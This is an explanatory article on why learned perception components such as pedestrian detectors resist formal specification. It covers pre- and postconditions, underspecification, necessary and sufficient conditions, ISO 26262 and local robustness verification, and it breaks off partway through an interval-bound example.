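# Formal specification of machine-learning tasks: why learned components resist it, and what relational and probabilistic specifications offer

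## What is a formal specification, and what is a learned component?

A formal specification is a mathematical statement of what a program must do, precise enough for a machine to check. The field of formal methods studies such statements and the ways of proving that a program meets them. Chip designers routinely use its tools, and programmers have used them to find bugs and security holes in software. Proof is attractive because it covers every input, not only the ones somebody tested.

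A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour developers fit to data instead of programming by hand. They collect example inputs labelled with the correct outputs, and an algorithm searches for a mathematical function that reproduces those outputs. Most software that recognises objects in images works this way. Formal methods were developed for hand-written programs and only partly apply to learned components. The size of modern neural networks is one reason, but a more basic one is that, for many of the tasks learned components perform, nobody has managed to write a specification.

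### Verification: a system, an environment and a property

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs. The first is a model of the system, S, which may be the text of a program, a circuit or the numbers inside a neural network. The second is a model of the environment, E, which covers whatever the system interacts with but does not control. The third is the formal specification, Φ, which is the property the system must have. The verifier returns yes if S satisfies Φ when it runs in E, and no if it does not. A no usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails. Some verifiers also supply a proof with a yes.

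For a lift controller, S is the control program, Φ is the requirement that the cabin never moves while a door is open, and E describes the motor, the doors and the passengers. Nobody can predict which buttons the passengers will press, so the engineer lets E contain every possible sequence of button presses. This simplification is safe because a property that holds for all sequences also holds for those that occur. However, the proof applies only to the environment that E describes. If door sensors sometimes stick and the engineer left this out of E, the proof does not cover a lift with a stuck sensor.

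Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that the same approach to E works for a car in city traffic. It may be impossible to list everything relevant in the car's surroundings, and a model that lets other road users do anything would produce too many far-fetched counterexamples to be useful. Specifying E is therefore a problem in itself for such systems, and verification would still need a Φ to check even if E were perfect.

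### Preconditions, postconditions and the sorting example

For a program that reads an input, computes and stops, Φ usually has a standard form, which goes back to work by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the late 1960s. A precondition P(x) describes the inputs x for which the program has to work. A postcondition Q(x, y) describes how the output y must relate to the input. If f is the function that the program computes, the specification reads:

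for all x, P(x) implies Q(x, f(x))

The formula means that whenever the input satisfies the precondition, the input and output together satisfy the postcondition. If the input violates the precondition, the formula is true whatever the program returns.

A routine in *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of the online textbook Software Foundations, which covers machine-checked proof, illustrates why the precondition matters. The routine inserts a number into a list, and its precondition is that the list is already in order. Given 7 and the list 1, 3, 4, 8, it moves past the 4 and places the 7 before the 8. Given 7 and the list 9, 2, it places the 7 before the 9 and stops, producing 7, 9, 2, which is out of order. This isn't a bug in the routine, because the caller broke the precondition by passing an unsorted list.

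The only precondition for sorting a whole list is that the input is a finite list of numbers. The postcondition is that the output is in order and is a rearrangement of the input. In the textbook's definition, a list is in order if it is empty, has one element, or has no element larger than the one after it. A rearrangement, in the usual mathematical sense, contains the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times. The list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 must therefore become 1, 1, 3, 4, 5.

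The postcondition needs both parts. A program that always returns the empty list produces an ordered output, and one that returns its input unchanged produces a rearrangement, but neither program sorts. A program that sorts but drops duplicates has a subtler fault. It turns 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 into 1, 3, 4, 5, which violates the second part of the postcondition, but it passes any test whose list has no repeated numbers.

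Together the two parts allow exactly one correct output for each input, because the smallest number has to come first, then the next smallest, and so on, with repeated numbers side by side. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls a specification complete if it admits exactly one output for every input that satisfies the precondition. A partial specification admits at least one output for each such input and may admit several. "The output is in order" is a partial specification of sorting. Every correct sorting program satisfies it, but so does a program that always returns the empty list. Any program that violates a partial specification is wrong, but a program can satisfy one and still be wrong in ways that the specification leaves open.

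A complete specification determines the result but not the method. Insertion sort, quicksort and mergesort arrange a list by different steps, but all three satisfy the same specification.

No proof can establish that a specification is the one people wanted. The 2020 edition of *Insertion Sort* therefore defines order twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing every pair of positions, and leaves proving that the two definitions agree as an exercise. Agreement raises confidence in the definition but does not show that it is the intended one. This is a small worry for sorting, since anyone can read the definition and see that it matches the ordinary meaning of "sorted". But Appel concedes at the start of *Verified Functional Algorithms*, the textbook that includes this chapter, that for many programs "we can't even specify" what correct behaviour would be.

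### What a trained classifier is

A classifier is a function that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to each input. Salay and Czarnecki give the example of a function called *Pedestrian*, which takes an array of pixels from a camera and returns "yes" if a pedestrian is present and "no" otherwise. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. The number of possible images is 256 to the power of 1.8 million, which has more than four million digits, so nobody can list the correct answer for every image.

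A neural network computes its output by arithmetic. It multiplies the input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple non-linear functions, and repeats this through many layers. Write w for all the weights together and f_w for the function that they determine. Training means choosing w. The developer gathers m images x₁ to x_m with their correct labels y₁ to y_m, and picks a loss function ℓ, which is small when the network's output agrees with the label and large when it does not. The training algorithm then looks for weights that make the following quantity as small as possible:

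L(w) = (1/m) · [ℓ(w, (x₁, y₁)) + … + ℓ(w, (x_m, y_m))] + λR(w)

The first term is the average loss over the examples. The second is an optional penalty that favours simpler functions, and the number λ sets its strength.

Suppose the network outputs a probability for each label, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct one, a common choice. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 for three images, the losses are about 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61, and the average is about 0.74. The third image contributes most of this. If a change to the weights raises the third probability to 0.5 and leaves the other two unchanged, the average falls to about 0.44. Training consists of a very large number of small adjustments of this kind.

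The result is a definite function. Anyone with the weights can compute its output for any image, so in the terms of the verification scheme, S is available. But training does not produce Φ, because the loss formula refers only to m images.

Salay and Czarnecki argue that the labelled examples are not themselves a specification. A specification covers a possibly infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set is always finite and is not guaranteed to represent the inputs that the component will meet. Agreement with the training examples does not verify the learned function either, because the algorithm built the function to agree with them. A network may also overfit by picking up incidental details of the training images. If most of the pedestrians in the training set walked in front of brick walls, a network could achieve a low loss by responding to bricks.

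### What test accuracy measures

Developers guard against overfitting by setting some labelled images aside before training. Test accuracy is the share of these images that the trained network labels correctly, so 9,300 right out of 10,000 gives 93%. Because the network wasn't trained on these images, test accuracy estimates how often it will be right on new images of the same kind.

Inputs are "of the same kind" when they come from the same input distribution, usually written D, which assigns probabilities to the inputs that may occur. Test accuracy estimates the probability that f_w(x) equals the correct label y when the pair (x, y) is drawn at random from D. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out in their 2018 survey, *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, that many theoretical guarantees about machine learning assume that the inputs in use come from the model's training distribution.

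Suppose, for example, that a detector is right on 98% of daytime images and 70% of night images. Its accuracy is 95.2% if nine in ten images are taken in daytime, but only 72.8% for a driver who travels mostly after dark, so that nine in ten are taken at night. Salay and Czarnecki also note that dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative data set contains few of them, and that the conditions of use may drift away from those under which the developers collected the data.

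Accuracy is also an average, so it does not show which inputs produce errors. A detector with 93% accuracy might make errors spread evenly over all images, or it might fail on nearly every person in a wheelchair.

### A pedestrian detector in an emergency brake

SMIRK is a concrete example of these ideas. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it as an open demonstrator of pedestrian automatic emergency braking on country roads, and describe it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). It runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

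A radar tracks objects in front of the car, and the software calculates the time to collision for any on a collision course. When that time falls below four seconds, a neural network has to decide from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The network draws a labelled box around each object it finds, but braking depends on the yes-or-no decision made by *Pedestrian*. A separate check is meant to reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. If the system recognises a pedestrian, a braking module applies the brakes at full power. The network is a perception component, a learned component that turns sensor data into statements about the world.

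The system may miss a pedestrian, or it may brake for something else, such as an animal or a traffic cone, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake in that case. Sudden braking without cause can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. Having the detector classify every uncertain case as a pedestrian is therefore not a solution.

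Borg and colleagues set numerical targets for how the network handles objects less than four seconds from collision. It must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%, and it may miss at most 7% of those within 50 metres. Because a single missed frame does less harm than a run of them, they also require that in 99% of sequences of five images, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. These are useful engineering targets, and the team's assurance process requires developers to check the network on data that had no influence on training. But none of the targets defines "pedestrian", so its meaning has to come from the labels on the test images.

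### Four uses of neural networks

How difficult this is for a developer depends on what the network does. Seshia and colleagues distinguish four uses. In an emergency braking system, the network handles perception inside a feedback loop. Its output affects the car's motion, which changes the camera images that the network receives next. The rest of the system is ordinary engineering, and the braking system as a whole can have a formal requirement even if the network has none. In end-to-end control, a single network turns sensor data into steering or braking commands, as in an experimental self-driving car built by a team at Nvidia. Such a network need not produce any intermediate statement, such as "pedestrian ahead", that someone could check.

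A network may also make stand-alone decisions, for instance on loan applications. The network is then the whole system under analysis, with no surrounding control loop to provide a requirement. Finally, researchers have trained networks to do the work of ordinary programs, such as sorting lists or processing strings of text. Seshia and colleagues note that the traditional complete specifications apply to these networks.

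Whether a specification is available therefore depends on the task, not on whether the component was learned from data. A network that sorts lists has to meet the same one-line specification as insertion sort, and a single wrongly ordered output proves it faulty, even though it may be hard to verify the network for all lists. A pedestrian detector would lack such a specification even if a programmer wrote it by hand. The precondition could be that x is an image from the car's camera. The postcondition would have to be that the output is "yes" exactly when x shows a pedestrian, but "x shows a pedestrian" has no definition in terms of pixel values, since people recognise pedestrians without being able to state a rule that covers all of them.

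## Why is it hard to write down what a perception component should do?

Several separate difficulties make it hard to define "shows a pedestrian" for an array of pixels. Some would remain however much work people put in, while others might be solved by a better simulator or clearer instructions for the people who label images.

### Defining a pedestrian by body parts

A natural first attempt is to describe a pedestrian by its parts. Salay and Czarnecki begin with an ordinary sentence: an object is a pedestrian if it has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing. They then translate it into first-order logic, a formal language built from variables, named properties and words such as "and" and "there exists":

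Ped1(I) ≡ Object(I) ∧ ∃ l, l′, t, a, a′, h ∈ I · Leg(l) ∧ Leg(l′) ∧ Torso(t) ∧ Arm(a) ∧ Arm(a′) ∧ Head(h) ∧ Connected(l, l′, t, a, a′) ∧ l ≠ l′ ∧ a ≠ a′

Here I is the image, ∃ means "there exist", and ∧ means "and". The inequalities at the end ensure that the two legs are distinct, and likewise the two arms.

A careful reader can find faults in the formula. It leaves out the standing posture, and its list of connected parts omits the head, so a body with its head lying beside it would qualify. It also excludes some pedestrians, such as a person with one arm or a person whose head is behind a road sign. Adding a clause to restore the standing posture would also exclude a person sitting in a wheelchair. More clauses could fix the two omissions and reduce the number of pedestrians wrongly excluded.

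However, Salay and Czarnecki point out a problem that adding clauses to the formula cannot fix. To apply the formula to 1.8 million numbers from a camera, a program must identify some group of pixels as a leg, and "leg" has no definition in terms of pixels either. They call this the grounding problem and relate it to the question in cognitive science of how symbols acquire meaning.

Breaking the parts down further does not obviously help. A program can check for "a long region with roughly parallel edges", but this definition of a leg also fits lamp posts and misses a leg under a long coat. Definitions this close to the pixels are easy to check but wrong, and a program cannot check the roughly correct definitions that refer to body parts.

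Salay and Czarnecki suggest using a specification language closer to images. Their example is the Deformable Part Model, which researchers have used to detect pedestrians. It is a kind of wire-frame figure whose parts can shift relative to each other. People can inspect such a model, but part of it is still learned from examples.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) states a property about stop signs by training a second network to recognise them and using that network inside the specification. The paper suggests that certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these "specification networks". A verifier can then check the formula, but a proof shows only that the network being verified behaves correctly if the second network recognises stop signs correctly, so the proof can still succeed when both have learned the same mistake.

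Newer systems use vision-language models, networks that take both images and text, in a similar role. *NePTune* (2025) turns each symbolic property into a plain-language question, and the model returns a probability for each object in the image. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) also takes its symbols from such a model and combines them with ordinary logical operators. These tools let a program evaluate Leg(l) on a photograph, but the meaning of "leg" then depends entirely on the outputs of a model for which nobody has a specification.

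### A complete specification would already be a classifier

Suppose somebody solved the grounding problem and wrote a complete postcondition Q(x, y) that a machine could check. A program could then report whether y is the correct label for an image x, and anyone could turn that program into a classifier. For *Pedestrian*, the classifier would test Q(x, "yes") and return "yes" if the test succeeded and "no" if it failed. With a thousand labels, it would test each in turn and return the one that passed. Exactly one would pass because the specification is complete, so the classifier would be correct on every image by definition.

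Writing such a specification is therefore at least as hard as writing a perfect classifier, and developers train networks because they cannot write even a good classifier by hand. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) also expresses the view, without deriving it, that specifying correct behaviour on the input space is no easier than programming a solution to the task.

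The same construction works for sorting, but it is too slow to be practical. A program could generate every rearrangement of a list and return the one that is in order. A list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements, so a computer that tested a billion per second could need 77 years. Testing one rearrangement takes at most 19 comparisons between neighbours, so the specification for sorting is short and easy to write, but finding a fast program is a separate task. With a classifier, there are so few possible outputs that a program that can check an answer can also find one quickly by trying them all.

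This argument assumes that Q depends only on the image and the label, and that it runs reasonably fast. If checking one image took a day, the classifier built from Q would be too slow to use in a car, and it would still be worth proving that a fast network matches Q.

A specification can also refer to something other than the image. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, propose to write specifications through the simulators that companies already use to train and test perception software. A simulator starts from a scene description s, which lists the objects and their positions, and draws an image g(s). For a detector f, a requirement could then read:

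for all scenes s, f(g(s)) = "yes" if and only if s contains a pedestrian

We can now check whether s contains a pedestrian by looking at a list. But as with sorting, an easy way to check an answer does not provide a practical way to find it. A classifier receives only the image, so it would have to search through all possible scenes for one that produces that image.

A proof of this requirement would cover every scene the simulator can draw, which no amount of testing could do, but it would cover nothing else. The grounding problem also remains, because the people who built the simulator decided what its pedestrians look like.

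### Which images should the specification cover?

The precondition for sorting can admit every finite list of numbers, but a detector's precondition would be far too broad if it admitted every array x of pixel values. An array of 1.8 million randomly chosen values looks like the static on an untuned television. Almost all arrays are of this kind, and only a tiny share are photographs. A verifier that searched them all would mostly report failures on images that no working camera produces.

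Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, use the term data manifold for the inputs that a network will meet in operation. They argue that specifications should cover only these inputs, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour elsewhere. This restriction is too lenient where a camera may break or somebody may tamper with its output, but it is sensible for ordinary operation. But they note that in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of the data manifold.

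Researchers have known about this gap since at least 2018. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) notes that reviews of the subject did not address how to characterise a set of images. Most research therefore kept to properties that avoid the question, such as local robustness, which requires the output to stay the same for every small change to one given input. The paper adds that it is difficult to prove anything useful about a large perception network if the only constraint is that every input number lies between −1 and 1. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggests deriving specifications from how training examples are distributed across the input space, but leaves this to future research.

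The most common workaround, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, is to draw a small region around each training image and treat these regions together as the set of realistic inputs. Geng and colleagues call this "data as specification" and show how little it covers. They used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, and measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any pixel.

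In one of their examples, the network classifies a test image as a 1, but it classifies a slightly altered copy of the closest training image, at a distance of only 0.2 from the original, as an 8. Any region around that training image in which the classification provably stays the same must therefore have a radius below 0.2, and the test image lies well outside it. When Geng and colleagues used the neighbourhoods of the training images as the specification, it covered none of the test images, because neighbourhoods small enough to verify were too small to contain them.

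### Context, purpose and disagreement

Even for a realistic image, the pixels may not determine the correct answer. Salay and Czarnecki mention that a figure in a shop window may be a mannequin, so a rule about pedestrians might have to exclude shop windows. To apply such a rule, a program first needs a description of the whole situation, including where the road is and which surfaces are windows.

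From some positions, a camera might record the same pixel values for a life-size poster of a person as for a real person. A component that detects people should answer "no" for the poster and "yes" for the person, but any function of the image must give the same answer for both. For such images, no specification that refers only to pixels can be complete. More information can help, such as a second image taken a moment later or the distance to each part of the figure.

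How often this happens depends on the task. In many perception problems, the input alone contains enough information to recover the label with high certainty, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) note in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They also describe an exception, in which a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that was not in the image.

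The correct answer also depends on what the rest of the system does with it. Salay and Czarnecki observe that if a car needs the detector only to avoid collisions, it can treat all obstacles alike, and confusing a mannequin with a person does no harm. If the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to know which one is a person. Similarly, the targets for the SMIRK emergency brake only cover distances up to 80 metres, so a "no" for a figure of a few pixels on the horizon is harmless there, but it might count as a mistake in a system that plans a route through a crowd.

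The people who label the training images settle such cases one at a time, deciding, for example, whether a child in a pram or someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. Two careful labellers may decide differently, and the data set then contains whichever answer its makers kept. Geng and colleagues show an MNIST test image labelled 7 for which the network's internal activity matched the pattern they had established for a 1, and they present it as a sign that the data themselves can be imperfect. One example does not show how common such cases are, but it does show that they occur even in one of the simplest recognition tasks. Written instructions can settle whether a person pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, but not whether an unclear stroke is a 1 or a 7 if only the writer knows which was meant.

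### Examples leave the function open

Without a specification, developers rely on labelled examples and test accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues investigated how much of a network's behaviour these determine. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many functions that perform about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The developer then gets one of these functions more or less by chance.

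Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days a person stays infectious, D. At the beginning, while almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate this difference, but not β and D separately. The growth rate is 0.1 per day both when β = 1.1 and D = 1 and when β = 0.15 and D = 20. Both pairs fit the early data equally well, but about 0.4% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second.

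In the main experiment, the team trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The team also produced 30 copies of a larger image classifier, BiT, from a single pretrained network, varying the random choices and starting weights of the last stage of training.

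D'Amour and colleagues then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular aspect of behaviour. One set altered the ImageNet photographs, for example by pixelating them. Another used ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

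| Test images | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but the ResNet-50 copies differed more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs also did little to predict which copies would perform well on the altered ones, so a developer could not have picked the better copies by test accuracy.

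The copies also disagreed about individual images. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%. Part of this rise is expected, because networks that are wrong most of the time can be wrong in many different ways. But the copies' accuracy on ObjectNet differed by more than it would if errors fell randomly among them, so some copies were better than others.

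These networks were trained identically on the same data, except for the random seed, but they failed differently. The data had therefore left part of their behaviour open, and the seed determined that part. Failures of this kind are also commonly explained by a mismatch between the training data and the conditions of use, but that mismatch alone should have made the networks fail in the same way.

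Tests on medical and language tasks gave similar results, though the evidence varied in strength. The accuracy of ten networks for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. For ten networks that classify skin conditions, the team found a possible effect for only one skin type and described the result as exploratory. They also trained 100 versions of a system based on the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. All the versions performed about equally well, but the correlation between the gender they associated with each occupation and the share of women in it ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

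These networks are old, but later research has found the same effect elsewhere. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review, found that 35% of the papers it covered dealt with conflicting predictions from equally good models, and notes that such conflicts are not always harmful. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) examines the issue in financial time series. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among models of similar accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose prediction can change when a developer swaps one of these models for another.

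D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that ordinary test accuracy does not guarantee. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) develops this idea and works out the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidate models. But somebody still has to say which behaviours are required. A developer who tests for pixelation, for example, has already specified that pixelation should not change the answer.

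### Some errors are expected

A classical specification must hold for every input, so a sorting program that fails on one list in a million is incorrect. SMIRK's target accuracy of 93%, by contrast, allows the network to be wrong in seven cases out of a hundred. Practically every pedestrian detector would fail a classical specification, so such a specification cannot distinguish a good detector from a dangerous one.

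Salay and Czarnecki point out that ordinary software also has an error rate, because it contains bugs. A programmer who finds a bug can usually fix it and restore the claim that the program works for every input, but nobody expects a detector to ever work for every input.

A specification can allow for expected errors by requiring correct behaviour with a certain probability instead of on every input. It must still define what counts as an error and which population of images the probability refers to. A developer could instead keep "for all" and exclude the difficult cases, by requiring correct answers only when a pedestrian is clearly visible. "Clearly visible" would then need a definition over pixels as well.

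### Is a complete specification impossible?

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia and colleagues say, without offering a proof, that specifying a learned component is hard, and "perhaps even impossible" if the task involves a version of the Turing test. A machine passes that test if its answers cannot be told apart from a person's. Recognising pedestrians is similar because the correct answer is what people would say. Their main point is that the component may not need a formal specification, since engineers can often state a requirement for the whole vehicle more easily. They think an approximate specification could be enough for testing the component itself.

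In *Deep Learning & Software Engineering*, a review that came out of a research workshop, Devanbu, Dwyer and colleagues (2020) note that a specification of pedestrian detection would have to account for distance, orientation, partly hidden bodies, and the natural variety of human shapes and poses. They accept that networks for such tasks are "inherently unspecifiable" in the sense of a complete specification. But they recommend working on partial specifications, such as a limit on the steering angle that a network may output, because these have already led to some progress.

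Geng and colleagues claim that specification is difficult, not that it is impossible, and they conclude that specifications should build on patterns of activity inside the trained network. The three positions are compatible. None of these researchers expects anyone to write a complete specification of pedestrian detection in terms of pixels, and they differ mainly over what to do instead.

A complete specification of a perception component is logically possible. The number of possible images is finite, so a table with the correct answer for each would be enough, provided that people could agree on the answers. A developer could also use the function that a trained network computes as a much shorter specification. The network would then satisfy the specification, but a proof of this would be worthless, because nobody would have reason to believe that the function captures what people mean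 by "pedestrian".

Perception components lack a complete specification that people can also understand. One of the conditions Salay and Czarnecki set for a useful specification of a learned component is that a person should be able to grasp its limits by examining it, and millions of weights do not meet this condition.

Some of the obstacles cannot be removed even in principle. Any complete specification that a machine can check from the image and label alone amounts to a classifier. A finite set of examples cannot determine the correct answer for every other image, although more data and stress tests can narrow the range of possible answers. When a poster of a person and a real person produce the same image, no specification over single images can be right about both.

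Other obstacles can be overcome with effort. Simulators already define the set of inputs exactly for artificial scenes, and better ones may come closer to real roads. Agreeing on whether a person with a bicycle counts as a pedestrian takes patience, but it doesn't require new theory. The conflict between requirements and expected errors is even easier to resolve, by stating the requirement as a probability.

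It is less clear whether the grounding problem, defining a word such as "leg" in terms of pixels, is impossible to solve or only difficult. Nobody has proved that such a definition cannot exist, and the success of trained networks suggests that some function comes close to one. But a definition good enough for a complete specification would be as hard to produce as a perfect recogniser, and so far the best recognisers have come from training, which produces them in a form that people cannot read.

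## Which parts of the task can be specified, and what do verification tools check?

Nobody has written a complete specification of pedestrian detection that people can understand, but engineers can write rules that determine the correct output for some images. They can also set requirements for the data and use verification tools to prove certain properties of the trained network.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

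Salay and Czarnecki recommend looking for conditions that determine the answer for some images and leave the others to the learned component. A sufficient condition, C_suf, holds only for images that show a pedestrian. A necessary condition, C_nec, holds for every image that shows one. As requirements on the function *Pedestrian*, they read:

for all images I, C_suf(I) implies Pedestrian(I) = "yes"

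for all images I, Pedestrian(I) = "yes" implies C_nec(I)

An image that satisfies C_suf must get a "yes", and an image that violates C_nec must get a "no". Training determines the answer only for images that satisfy C_nec but not C_suf, so the developer looks for conditions that leave as few of these images as possible.

Defining a pedestrian as something with legs, arms, a torso and a head fails because it excludes a person in a wheelchair. The exclusion would not be a fault if the description were used only as a sufficient condition, since an image that doesn't meet a sufficient condition may still show a pedestrian. However, to apply either one, a program still has to find a leg among the pixels.

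Salay and Czarnecki's example of a necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. This rule is easier to check because it requires only an object's outline and its distance, and radar could supply the distance. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an object 20 metres away is 150 pixels high in the image. The object is then 150 × 20 / 1,000 = 3 metres tall, so the detector must classify it as not a pedestrian, whatever it looks like.

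Salay and Czarnecki claim only that such conditions hold with high likelihood. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, exceeded their height limit, so a detector that recognised him would have broken the rule. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had set the limit at 9 feet, which would have included him. A higher limit has fewer exceptions, but it also rules out fewer signs and lorries.

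Developers can use the height rule to find wrong labels in the training data, penalize violations in the loss, or check the trained network. The car's software can also check for violations on the road. In one design that Salay and Czarnecki describe, the car relies on the learned detector unless the detector's confidence is low, in which case it treats every object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This fallback would be far too cautious for normal use, but it still excludes the tallest objects.

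Context can supply further conditions, for example that a pedestrian must be within a certain distance of the road. Statistical knowledge is weaker. If the detected pedestrians' heights do not fit the known distribution of human heights, something is probably wrong, but the mismatch does not show which detections are mistaken.

Some safety requirements do not need a learned component. Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be completely specified, and that ordinary signal processing can meet the specification using radar or laser data. They would require developers to program such functions by hand and to use machine learning only for functions that cannot be completely specified.

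They also set four conditions for any specification of a learned component. It must cover a large, possibly infinite, set of cases, and its meaning must be mathematically precise. A person must be able to understand its limits by examining it, and a program must be able to draw conclusions from it. A folder of labelled photographs covers too few cases, and an ordinary English sentence is not precise enough. The height rule meets all four conditions but leaves most of the task unspecified.

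### The problem with ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is an international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which concerns harm from malfunctioning systems. It aims to make dangerous faults unlikely by requiring careful work at every stage of development. Engineers identify hazards, set safety goals, and derive increasingly detailed requirements from them, down to the individual software unit. At each stage they check the result against the requirements from the stage before. The standard has four levels of rigour, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest.

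Salay and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, pointed out that this procedure assumes a full specification of every component. Under requirement 6.4.1 of the 2011 edition, developers must write safety requirements for each software function whose failure could violate a safety requirement at the level above. Under requirement 8.4.3, they must describe each software unit's behaviour in enough detail to implement it. Nobody can write such a description for a pedestrian detector, so its developers cannot meet these requirements as written.

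Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the standard this affects. They went through its verification and testing methods and weighted each by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a component has no specification but engineers can understand how it works inside, 50% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods remain usable. If it has a specification but nobody can interpret the component, 26% of the verification methods and 97% of the testing methods remain usable. Neural networks for perception usually have both problems.

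Their amended requirement, 6.4.1ML, allows an incomplete specification if developers write the strongest partial specification they can for each safety requirement and specify the data set for training and testing. Under an addition to requirement 6.4.8, developers must also show that the partial specification and the data set together adequately cover the component's possible inputs. These are researchers' proposals, not part of the standard.

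A companion standard, SOTIF, was still being written at the time. It covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, for instance because an algorithm has reached the limits of its performance. According to Salay and Czarnecki, it addressed such limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests, but set no specific requirements for developing the software.

### Requirements on the data set

Salay and Czarnecki want the data set to cover the component's possible inputs, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. They suggest dividing the inputs into classes, using methods from software testing. For a pedestrian detector, a developer could distinguish three kinds of light, three kinds of weather and three ranges of distance, which makes 27 combinations. The developer might require 500 images for each combination, but 2,000 for each one with a pedestrian close to the car at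 night, and extra images near the boundaries between classes.

A program can check whether a dataset has the required number of images in each class by counting them. But people still have to label the images, and all 500 in a class could show adults in dark coats if the developer did not consider age and clothing.

*Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025), a survey of research on this problem, lists relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance as criteria for the data. To apply such criteria, developers need something to compare a data set with, and Shahbeigi and Hawkins found only one project that offers a benchmark for this. Labels can also introduce errors. In an experiment cited in the survey, people labelled a set of web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their own first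 labels.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins also recommend partial specifications, with monitoring during operation to cover the gaps, but concede that it is hard to say when a partial specification is sufficient. Hawkins helped write AMLAS, a set of guidelines for the safety of learned components. According to the survey, AMLAS clarifies what developers need to demonstrate but does not give detailed methods for doing so.

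The survey also calls for robustness requirements, so that a detector works in rain as well as in sunshine, but it found no generally accepted formal definition of robustness.

### Local robustness and interval bounds

Researchers who build verification tools do have an exact definition of one narrow kind of robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε, if:

for all x′, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x)

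Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, often measured as the largest difference between any pair of corresponding numbers. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) explains that research has concentrated on this property, local robustness, because it still applies to images and text, where it is often impractical or impossible to specify what the network should do. For example, a developer can state it without defining what a pedestrian is.

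In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark with colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and a radius of 1/255. Each of an image's 3,072 brightness values may then rise or fall by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Up to 3^3,072 images, a number with 1,466 digits, lie within this distance of the original. That is too many to test one by one, so verification tools calculate with ranges of values.

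The simplest way to do this is with interval bounds. Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that computes:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = h₁ − h₂

It outputs "yes" if s is positive and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.7, 0.5), h₁ is 1.2, h₂ is 0.2 and s is 1.0, so the output is "yes".

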